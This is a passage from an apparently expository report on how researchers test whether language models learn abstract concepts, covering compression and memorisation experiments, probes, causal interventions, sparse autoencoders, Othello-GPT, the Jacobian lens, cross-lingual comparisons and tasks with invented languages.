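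The grammar allows 2 million sentences, and the training set contained 1 million of them. A model that had memorised the training set could encode each of its sentences in log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits, only one bit fewer than a model that had learned just the grammar. Learning the categories, by comparison, saves 14.51 bits per sentence. The compression rate alone therefore barely distinguishes a model that has learned the grammar from one that has also memorised every training sentence.

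The difference is enormous for new sentences. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the training sentences has almost none left for others, so the code length of those others grows without limit. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked the code lengths of training and new sentences in models of three sizes over a million training steps, or about 128 passes through the data. In all three models, both code lengths at first fell together towards 20.93 bits. They stayed near that value in the smallest model. In the middle one, training sentences later took slightly fewer bits and new ones took more, and in the largest the gap became wide.

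Ranking individual sentences by code length gives the same result. Early in training, new sentences were as likely as training sentences to have the shorter code. By the end, the middle model gave about 88% of training sentences a shorter code than the typical new sentence, and the largest model did so for nearly all of them.

Capacity may explain why size made such a difference. The training sentences used 50,000 of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations, and listing which ones takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count from their layer sizes, the three models have about 2,000, 29,000 and 210,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, they could hold about 7,000, 105,000 and 750,000 bits. The smallest had no room for the list, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty. Minimum description length favours storing the list, because it saves one bit on each of a million sentences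 and takes only 100,000 bits. The shortest total code here therefore includes the list, even though it is harmful on new sentences.

A network represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. In a related experiment, the researchers fed the network points that lay between two categories and belonged to no word. Early in training, the network predicted the words that follow the nearer category, and its predictions changed smoothly as the point moved from one category to the other. In the largest model, long training destroyed this pattern. Even the point at the centre of a category no longer produced the right predictions, although the model still did fairly well with real words.

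Wang and colleagues present these results as a challenge to Morris and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that a model generalises only after it has filled its capacity with memorised data. The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because Morris and colleagues mostly compared finished models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on one large dataset. A model could learn categories first and still end up memorising everything if it has enough capacity and trains on the data enough times. Large language models train on most web text for far fewer than 128 passes, so they are better compared with the early part of these training runs.

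Real language has no known minimum like 20.93 bits, but researchers can still test whether a model begins to distinguish groups of words before it distinguishes the words within them. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, took this question from research on how children learn language. On one account, children learn abstract patterns early and apply them to new verbs, while on another, they store the phrases they hear with each verb and generalise later.

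Jian and Manning used saved copies of GPT-2 small from 450 points in its training. They compared verbs of giving, such as "sell" and "grant", with verbs of motion, such as "walk" and "flee". Both kinds can come before "to the", but people sell things to the public and walk to the airport. For each verb, they averaged the model's next-word predictions over many real sentences, then measured how much these averages differed between any two verbs. If the model learned verb by verb, its predictions for "sell" and "grant" should have diverged before its predictions for the two groups did.

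The model did not go through a stage at which it distinguished individual verbs but not their groups. The groups of giving and motion verbs separated 50 training steps before verbs within either group began to differ. With a second pair of groups, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. The absence of a verbs-only stage is better evidence than the 50-step lead, because a statistical test identified one change and a rising average identified the other, and the two methods may not be equally sensitive.

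Jian and Manning tested whether counting which nouns follow which verbs would produce the same order, building up the counts from GPT-2's own training data. With little data, the giving verbs differed from each other because each had occurred with its own few nouns, and they became more alike only as the counts grew. GPT-2 never went through that early phase, so it was not simply collecting examples for each verb. It had learned something about the group within the first few hundred of 400,000 steps.

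The same held for two points of grammar, whether a verb takes an object and how relative clauses work. However, the model learned relative clauses at different times for different verbs. It began to handle them at about step 950 with verbs like "meet" and at about step 1,900 with verbs of giving. Its abstractions were broader than single words but narrower than the general grammatical rule. The study covers only one small model and one language.

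These experiments count against the idea that models abstract only when they have no space left. They are also evidence for abstraction in the sense used here, because the models treated different words alike based on their shared role. In the invented language, that role depends only on word order, so a model can learn it without knowing anything outside the text. The verb groups come closer to meaning, since one goes with recipients and the other with places. But the experiment tested only the model's next-word predictions, not whether it can combine the idea of a recipient with other ideas or draw conclusions from it.

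### Text written after training ended

A model cannot have memorised text written after its training data ended, so if it relied on memorised passages, it should compress that text less well than earlier text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 14 models from 2023 in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*. They measured how well each model compressed text from every month between 2017 and late 2023.

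The table gives the results for LLaMA-65B, whose training data came mostly from 2020 or earlier. Gzip has no training data, so its figures show whether the newer text was harder to compress in general.

| Text | LLaMA-65B, 2017–2022 (% of raw size) | LLaMA-65B, 2023 | Gzip, 2017–2022 | Gzip, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.57 | 4.67 | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| BBC news | 7.24 | 7.99 | 36.5 | 37.3 |
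| Computer code | 3.30 | 3.76 | 17.9 | 16.2 |
| Scientific papers | 8.39 | 8.38 | 33.1 | 33.0 |

The model compressed new Wikipedia text, news and code less well than older text. Its compressed Wikipedia files were 31% larger for the new text, while gzip's hardly changed in size. The real difference is probably larger, because the earlier period includes two years of text the model had mostly not seen. The Wikipedia sample also follows the same 500 articles from month to month, so the 2023 versions repeat a good deal of older text.

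Stored passages probably explain part of the loss on Wikipedia. LLaMA-65B compressed the older articles to half the relative size of the older news, although gzip compressed the two about equally well. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA compressed them to similar relative sizes, 7.4% for Wikipedia and 8.1% for news. The larger model seems to have used its extra capacity to store parts of the encyclopedia. But new text also contains new names and events, and even a reader who understood the politics of 2020 very well would be surprised by the news in 2023. The increase therefore cannot be read as a measure of memorisation alone.

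Even so, LLaMA-65B compressed the 2023 news to 8% of its original size, less than a quarter of the size gzip achieved. Most of its advantage came from regularities that still held three years later. This is strong evidence against the view that such models only reproduce memorised text, but it is compatible with the more careful sceptical view, because common phrases and sentence patterns also change slowly.

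Scientific papers from 2023 report findings that were not in the training data, yet every model compressed them slightly better than older papers. Li and colleagues suggest that academic writing has a consistent style. If they are right, the models compressed the new papers well largely because they had learned how scientists write, and much less because they had learned enough science to predict the findings.

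## How researchers look for concepts inside a model

Researchers look at a network's internal states because the length of a code does not show whether the model has learned some science or only how scientists write. Each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token it processes. An activation with 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. Researchers often assume that a property corresponds to a direction in this space. For grammatical number, for example, the activations for sentences with plural subjects would lie further along one direction than those for sentences with singular subjects.

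### Probes

To find out whether a model's activations carry information about grammatical number, researchers run the model on a few thousand sentence openings, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and save the activations from one layer. They label each opening singular or plural and train a probe to predict the label from the activation, leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each value in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "plural" if the total exceeds a threshold. The researchers then test the probe on openings it was not trained on.

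A high probe score is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns. Activations usually retain which words the model has just read, so a large probe could learn a list of plural nouns and ignore anything the model computed about grammar. An activation cannot contain more information about a sentence than the sentence itself does, so a powerful enough probe would also succeed on the raw text.

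In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the probe's score on the random labels from its score on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 93% on random labels has a selectivity of only 4 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the model. Scores of 96% and 70% would give a selectivity of 26 points and be much better evidence.

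Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes were not very selective. Taking selectivity into account could change which layer seemed to represent a property best. In ELMo, a language model from 2018, probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but they were considerably more selective on the second.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) used minimum description length to measure the probe's learning in bits. A sender transmits labels to a receiver, and both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. In one of their two methods, prequential coding, both sides retrain the probe after each batch of labels. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half singular and half plural, which would take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. If the probe learns the distinction after 50 labels, the rest take almost no bits and the total is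 little more than 50. If it needs 600 labels, the total is over 600 bits, even though both probes may end up equally accurate. Voita and Titov found that description length clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones, and real labels from random ones, where accuracy often did not.

Neither correction helps if the probe has found something that only correlates with the property. Millière and Buckner describe probes trained to tell whether a statement is true. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" share a topic and most of their words, but have opposite truth values. A probe that responds to familiar pairings of words would get the negation wrong nearly every time. To catch errors like this, researchers need test sentences in which the property isn't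 correlated with the features that usually accompany it.

### Causal interventions

A network may also carry information that it never uses. To test for use, researchers change the activation and check whether the output changes as they predicted. If *h* is the activation and *v* is the direction for plural, with length 1, they can erase the information about number by computing

h − (h · v)v

or make the activation "more plural" by adding a multiple of *v*. Millière and Buckner report an experiment that erased information about number and found that the model then made more mistakes in matching verbs to subjects. This shows that the model had been using that information.

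The prediction has to be specific, because damaging a network will change its output somehow. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) adopts a formal definition of when a direction represents an attribute. Moving along the direction must make the attribute more probable without changing the probability of any other attribute that can vary independently. For example, moving along a direction for plural should change "is" to "are" without changing the tense or the topic.

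Xiong also proposes how such directions could form concepts. Each attribute, such as "has feathers" or "can fly", divides the space in two at some threshold. BIRD would be the region where a set of these conditions holds, and adding "can hunt" would narrow it to birds of prey. This would explain how a model could combine two concepts into a new one, by requiring both sets of attributes at once. Like the classical theory, the proposal has trouble with exceptions, since a definition of BIRD that includes flying leaves out penguins, though Xiong reduces this problem by letting membership come in degrees. The evidence is also not fully independent, because GPT-4o, another language model, chose the attributes and decided which animals have them. A good match may therefore partly reflect what language models have in common.

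Interventions can also help show that a state misrepresents something. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether a probe reads the subject as plural at that point and, if so, shifting the activation towards singular. If the model then writes the correct verb, it probably made the mistake because it had represented the subject as plural.

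Researchers can also use interventions to study a whole procedure. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, a transformer learned to find the value of a variable in small programs, as in "a = 7, b = a, what is b?" The researchers changed activations at different points and found that the network moved values between positions in the same way whatever the variables and values were. Early in training, it had relied on shallow shortcuts. Such a general procedure is more abstract than a list of associations, though training only on these programs favors learning it more strongly than training on ordinary text does.

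The main danger is that an edit might directly raise the probability of the output word. Adding enough of a direction for the word "are" would make a model write "are" regardless of how it represented the subject. A better test is to check for several effects at once. If the model now represents the subject as singular, it should also write "it" instead of "they" in the next sentence.

### Sparse autoencoders

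Probes and edits require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that searches activations for recurring directions without labels for their meaning. It is useful because single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks use overlapping directions to represent more properties than they have dimensions. This works as long as only a few properties are present at once.

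For an activation *x*, the autoencoder computes a very long list of strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up learned directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where *b* is a constant. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes using many features, so most strengths end up at zero. A feature is one entry in the list together with its direction. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and long directions. As in the formula from Queloz and Beckmann, λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with accuracy.

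The features come without names, so researchers collect the passages on which a feature is strongest, and a person or another language model describes what they share. Researchers can test the description by using it to predict where else the feature will be active, since a feature that is strongest on passages about bridges may also be weakly active on many passages about other things. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The response to both text and pictures is evidence of abstraction, because no wording is common to all the cases. The steering result is weaker evidence, because strengthening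 a mere association with the bridge could have had much the same effect.

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters. The standard automatic method of labelling features gave the resulting features scores similar to those from trained transformers, probably because text already has a lot of structure, some of which survives in a random network. For example, a feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to label. A network that has learned nothing can't contain learned concepts, so a feature that is easy to describe isn't necessarily a learned concept.

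Defenders can reply that features in trained networks are more often abstract, while those in random networks are mostly tied to particular words. Heap and colleagues themselves roughly measured this difference and recommended comparing every result with one from a random network. This reply answers the objection for features that group differently worded passages, but not for the many features that people have judged only by how readable their labels are.

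Another objection is that the features have had limited practical use. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple linear probes recognised harmful requests better than probes built on sparse-autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar data, and the team gave work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. If the model worked with these features, one would expect them to help. Defenders usually reply that a probe needs labelled examples of a concept someone has already thought of, while an autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for. That is a good reason to keep using autoencoders, but it doesn't show that the model itself uses the features they find. A larger autoencoder also often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so researchers cannot work out how many concepts a model has by counting features.

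### Othello-GPT

Researchers have applied all these methods to a small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Working out which moves are legal therefore requires knowing where each player's discs are.

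Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C4", taken from about 20 million computer-generated games. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only about 0.01% of the time. To check that it had not memorised games, they trained another copy without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. This copy also made almost no illegal predictions in the excluded games.

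They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than a fifth of the squares wrong, but probes that were small neural networks got fewer than 2% wrong. The same kind of neural probe got about a quarter wrong on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe's own learning could not explain its success. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes also worked well if pieces were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. The network represented the board in these categories, which the first researchers had not tried.

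To intervene, researchers changed the activation so that the probe classified one square as holding the other player's disc. Millière and Buckner note that the network's predicted moves changed to ones that would be legal on the altered board. In Li's experiments, this worked even for positions that could never arise in a real game. Sparse autoencoders have also found features that match parts of the board, but they recovered its state less completely than linear probes did.

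According to later research that Millière and Buckner review, the network seems to work out the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, rather than a single, consistent procedure. These rules sometimes conflict, but together they usually give the right answer. One rule might be that a square is empty if nobody has played there yet.

People who think that prediction leads to understanding see Othello-GPT as a clear success, because the network was given no information about a board, yet learned to track one as the best way to predict moves. Sceptics see the local rules as surface patterns, and point out that a system with a proper model of the game would apply the rules in the same way everywhere. Millière and Buckner also mention a stricter standard, on which a world model must support planning, and find no evidence that the network simulates possible futures.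 This last point should not count for much here, because the 20 million games consisted of random legal moves, so planning to win would not have helped the network predict them.

Separating the state of the board from the method of computing it partly resolves the dispute. The state "this square holds an opponent's disc" meets most of this report's definition of a concept. It is the same for a huge number of move lists, it combines freely with the states of other squares, even in impossible positions, and the network uses it in new games. The local rules are a reason to doubt that the network also has a general concept of trapping a line of discs.

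However, Othello is an unusually favourable case for the argument from compression. Suppose 40 squares are empty and 10 of them are legal moves, all equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode the next move. One that spreads it evenly over all the empty squares needs about 5.3 bits. Keeping track of the board therefore saves 2 bits on that one move, whereas identifying the murderer in the earlier example saved 5 bits in an entire novel. A list of moves also determines the board completely, while text leaves out much of what happened in the world.

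### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for concepts in full-sized chatbots, mainly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find what a model could put into words, even if it was not about to do so. The idea comes from research on human consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can report a plan to go shopping and reason with it, but cannot do the same with the processes that control their breathing.

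Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a tiny change in an activation would alter what the model goes on to say, now or later in the text. The matrix of all these effects is known as a Jacobian. It differs from one text to another, so the researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts to find effects that hold in general. If *J* is the average matrix for a layer, *h* an activation and *W* the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for tokens, the lens gives each token a score by computing

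W J h

after a step that rescales the numbers. The highest-scoring tokens serve as a rough list of what the model has in mind at that point. Each token also gets its own direction, which researchers can use to edit activations.

In one test, the model had to continue "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

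The swap might have changed the answer without any middle step if the spider direction already contained some of the direction for "8". To rule this out, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves, and found that swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network. The lens also showed middle steps in arithmetic. When the larger Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 highest, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers.

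Another experiment comes close to testing Evans's requirement that concepts recombine. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for France with the one for China in questions about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap made the model give the correct answer for China to all three. The researchers tried swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. This is good evidence that some representations can serve many purposes, although almost half the trials failed even at double strength.

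The study also shows that a probe can mislead researchers about what a model uses, since most of what the probes picked up in this case had little effect on the answer. The researchers built probes for the unspoken middle steps by averaging activations over prompts that hinted at the same thing in different words. They then split each probe's direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the swap from affecting the lens part.

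Much of what a language model does, including work that depends on quite abstract information, does not seem to involve these directions. In one experiment, researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one while the model processed a Spanish passage. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in the same language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. So a model can hold information about the same property in more than one form, and editing one form may not change the others.

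The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of the test, the model's accuracy on questions with a middle step fell close to zero. The model also did much worse at decoding shift ciphers and writing summaries, but could still classify reviews and answer multiple-choice questions. Most of its next-token predictions on ordinary text changed far less. Average loss would therefore be a poor measure of the lost ability, as with the murderer's name in the detective novel.

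Anthropic studied its own models, but it also published outside comments in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, replicated the central findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. He was convinced that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but was less sure of the details. For instance, Paris and France might share a general "Frenchness" direction, so that swapping the country changes the capital without a separate step. He thinks the timing of the swaps makes this unlikely in Claude. But on some of his own prompts for Qwen, swapping the middle step worked about as well as swapping the answer, so a shared direction may explain the result in some cases.

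Nanda regards the lens as comparable to sparse autoencoders. In his view, it takes less compute and is easier to use, but it can find only concepts that have a one-token name. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that limit. They also say that they cannot interpret some of the lens's lists, and that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model connects the three. Millière and Buckner cite separate research suggesting that models can connect an object with its attributes by giving them a common tag, but the lens does not detect such tags.

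A model's explanation of how it reached an answer is not always accurate. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. The swaps are therefore better evidence of concepts than the model's own explanations. They show that some internal states stand for the same thing under different descriptions and help the model answer different questions. But the questions were mostly about well-known facts, such as the capital of China, and the model may have learned each link separately. The experiments do not show how far it could use the same states to draw conclusions that were not already familiar from its training data.

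### Comparing languages

If a model represents what a sentence means, the representation should be similar when the same sentence appears in another language. Researchers can run a model on a sentence and its translation and check whether the two sets of activations are closer to each other than to those of unrelated sentences. They can also train a probe on English and test it on Thai, or edit an internal state while the model processes one language and check whether its answer in another language changes correctly. Languages with different scripts make the best comparison, because languages with the same script, such as French and English, can share many names and spellings. Words that look alike but differ in meaning are also useful. The German word "Gift" means "poison", so in a German sentence its representation should be closer to the English "poison" than to the English "gift".

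Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The lens showed the English word "big" in the middle layers before the model answered 大 ("big"). When the researchers replaced the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). This suggests that the model represented the answer in a way that did not depend on Chinese wording. Nanda is more cautious about the further conclusion that the model thinks in English. Words for the same thing may have similar directions in every language, and English tokens may rank highest only because they tend to get more extreme scores.

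In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that different languages share. They studied 20 models using 1,000 sentences in each of six languages, including Chinese, Thai and Swahili. They called a single row or column of a parameter matrix a "neuron", and counted it as active on a sentence if setting it to zero changed the model's output by more than a threshold. They called neurons consistently active in all six languages "shared". They called the other neurons consistently active in a given language "exclusive" to it, even though their formula allowed such a neuron to be consistently active in up to four others.

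Shared and exclusive neurons each made up roughly 0.3% of the total. Switching off either group made the models' predictions much worse, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. Chen and colleagues measured the damage to predictions as the rise in perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits. They then divided the damage per shared neuron by the damage per exclusive neuron, so a ratio above 1 means that shared neurons matter more on average. They report that this ratio tends to be higher in newer models with better multilingual scores, and interpret the trend as the emergence of abstract thought.

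That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The sentences in each language came from web text and were not translations of each other, so the test did not compare the same content. A neuron that helps the model deal with punctuation, or keeps its calculations stable on any text, would count as shared, and switching it off could do great damage. The experiment shows that the model uses some of the same neurons for different languages. To show that it also uses the same representations of meaning, researchers would need to find internal states that change with the content of a sentence and stay the same when someone translates it.

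| Method | What a positive result shows | How it most often misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations carry information about a property | The probe learned the property itself, or found something that usually accompanies it |
| Causal intervention | The model uses a state to produce its output | The edit promotes an output word directly or disturbs other processing |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations contain a recurring direction that people can describe | A readable label hides a feature tied to one word, which an untrained network could also have |
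| Jacobian lens with swaps | The model uses a state linked to a particular word in reaching an answer | Related words share directions, so a swap changes more than one concept |
| Comparison across languages | The model processes different languages partly in the same way | The shared parts handle text in general, not a particular meaning |

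## Whether models apply concepts when familiar patterns mislead

Researchers can also look for concepts without examining a model's internals. They set tasks in which a concept and a familiar pattern of wording lead to different answers, and see which answer the model gives. Ordinary questions are of little use because the concept and the pattern usually lead to the same answer.

The table uses invented figures to compare a model that has a concept with one that relies on familiar wording. Dividing one model's chance of giving a particular answer by the other's shows how strongly that answer favours one explanation over the other.

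| Question | Right with the concept | Right from wording alone | A right answer favours the concept by | A wrong answer favours wording by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Wording misleads | 80% | 5% | 16 to 1 | 4.75 to 1 |
| Wording misleads, and the task is very hard | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A right answer to an ordinary question is hardly evidence that a model has a concept. When the wording misleads, both right and wrong answers are informative. But if the task is also hard for another reason, such as needing a long calculation, even a model with the concept will usually fail. A wrong answer is then almost no evidence that the model lacks the concept, though a right answer is still strong evidence that the model has it.

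The table only compares two explanations. If some third mechanism would also give the right answers, a perfect score cannot rule it out.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A test can create a conflict by keeping a familiar procedure but changing one of its conventions. In ordinary arithmetic, 35 + 47 is 82. In base 9, each column is worth nine times the one to its right, and the same sum gives 83, because 5 and 7 make one nine with three left over. Someone who understands why we carry can get this answer by carrying at nine instead of ten.

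*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared language models on ordinary and changed versions of 11 tasks, including arithmetic, logical deduction, programming, drawing and spatial reasoning. A model that applied a general procedure should do about equally well on both. The models did consistently and substantially worse on the changed versions, so at least part of their skill depended on the usual conventions. They may still have had a general procedure, since most people who understand place value would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10.

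A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to explain such a drop. In a typical puzzle, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to change *ijkl* in the same way. One team reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved these puzzles as well as people did. Two other teams then replaced the alphabet with a shuffled one, among other changes, and found that the models did much worse. They took this as a sign that the models depended on similar puzzles in their training data. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) replies that language models are known to be bad at counting. To find the letter two places after *g* in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to locate *g* and count along the list, whereas it may have memorized the usual alphabet. If counting is the obstacle, these puzzles belong in the last row of the table, and the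 failures are weak evidence about whether the model understood the analogy.

Models that work through a problem in steps seem to depend less on the usual conventions. For example, McCoy and colleagues found that earlier models did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones, but this gap mostly disappeared with o1. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from answering without working through the steps, rather than from lacking the rule. Comparing o1 with older models cannot settle this, because they differ in many other ways. Running one model both with and without written steps is more informative.

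### Invented languages

To test the strong version of the stochastic-parrot argument, Zimmerman and colleagues used invented languages. They described the rules of each language in English and gave no example of a finished answer. The rules required letter combinations, word orders and meanings that are rare or unknown in ordinary text, so familiar patterns would usually lead a model away from the right answer.

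The study tested five model settings. Two used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with and without "thinking", which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. The others were OpenAI's GPT-4o, OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3 70B, a base model trained mainly to predict the next token. Each setting produced 50 separate outputs for each of seven rules, for a total of 1,750 across the five settings. Most rules came in three wordings so that the results would not depend on one phrasing.

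In the simplest family of tasks, the researchers asked the model to write stories of about 20 sentences. In one version, they asked for an ordinary English story. In another, they also asked for an ordinary story, but the prompt listed some letter pairs that are very rare in English. In the last, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. They measured the share of letter pairs in each story that came from the list. The table gives the medians.

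| Setting | Ordinary story (%) | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt (%) | Story in the new language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3, no thinking | 0 | 4.2 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

For the top three rows, the researchers first removed material that was not part of the story, such as repetitions of the prompt. If models used the strange letters only because they had just read them, the last two columns would be similar. They are very different for every setting except Llama 3, where the difference could easily be chance. Seeing the pairs had a small effect, so the models were not responding to the instruction alone. These results show that most of the models could tell a list they were meant to use from one they were meant to ignore, but not that they had concepts of what the stories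 were about.

In the second family, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. A stricter version required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first and seem random. This goes against a strong pattern in English, where neighbouring verbs are usually related. The researchers measured relatedness by cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that represent two words and is near zero for unrelated ones. In all five settings, the verbs were less similar under the stricter rule. This is better evidence of abstraction, because the instruction specified only a relation between meanings, not particular words. However, the models marked fewer verbs correctly under the stricter rule.

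The hardest family consisted of translations. One rule describes two languages with the same verb roots. Language A puts the verb last and marks past tense with *-qw*, present with *-jx* and future with *-kz*. Language B puts the verb straight after the subject and uses the same three endings differently: *-jx* is past, *-kz* present and *-qw* future. B also describes relatives by their place in time. John's grandfather is *vfmqimqiJohn*, literally "he-before-before-John", and *px* means "she". The model has to translate this from A into B:

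*Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw.*

It means "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." The translation takes four steps:

1. Move the verb *gjyqazk* ("speak") from the end of the first sentence to just after *Mary*.
2. Change its past-tense ending from *-qw* to *-jx*. If the model copied the old ending, Mary would be about to speak in the future.
3. Work out how to say "Mary's mother". A grandfather is "he" with two *befores*, so a mother must be "she" with one: *px* + *mqi* + *Mary*.
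4. Use the same expression in the second sentence and change *qtoqw* ("smiled") to *qtojx*.

The answer is *Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.* The third step matters most for the question of concepts because the rule doesn't give B's word for "mother". The model has to treat a generation as a step back in time and combine that idea with "she".

A second translation rule replaces words with digits and punctuation. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes *354075608095!-*. The opening 354 is a pronoun (3) that is female (5) and possessive (4). Zero is a space, 75 is a female parent, 6 works like *'s*, 8 is "cat", and 95 is "was". The exclamation mark makes the feeling positive. The prompt spells the digits out as words, so a model cannot copy any of the answer from it.

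The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 1 by comparing short runs of its characters with those in the correct answer. On the first rule, outputs from all five settings scored higher than random strings. This was easy to do, because even the untranslated sentence shares *Mary*, *gjyqazk* and *qto* with the answer. The models differed much more on the second rule, where Qwen3 with thinking had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. Qwen3 with thinking also sometimes produced exactly the right translation, which is practically impossible by chance.

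Qwen3 has the same parameters with and without thinking, so its low score without thinking, which was no higher than GPT-4o's, cannot mean that the network was incapable of the task. It needed intermediate steps to apply the rules together, and testing it only without thinking would have underestimated it.

It seems very unlikely that the models had seen these languages in training and copied the answers. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers. The only match was a paraphrase of one instruction, that zero stands for a space, which appeared on pages about embroidery patterns and email links. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 are private, so outsiders cannot check them directly.

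The study is a preprint and the first of two planned parts. Its central claim is that some language models, under some conditions, follow rules that superficial statistics cannot explain. A few exact answers to the hard translations are enough to support this, but the many failures would count against a claim that models do so reliably. The researchers do not claim to have shown reasoning, and they looked only at outputs, so they cannot say what representations produced them. They chose models partly for openness and simplicity as well as strength, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so these models' failures are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

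### A model that predicts orbits

A model can pass a test like this because the prompt states the rule. It is harder to find out whether a model has discovered a rule by itself. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts the positions of planets well has discovered Newton's laws or only regularities that suit that one task.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens. Its only input was the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and it had to predict the next ones. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating each planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

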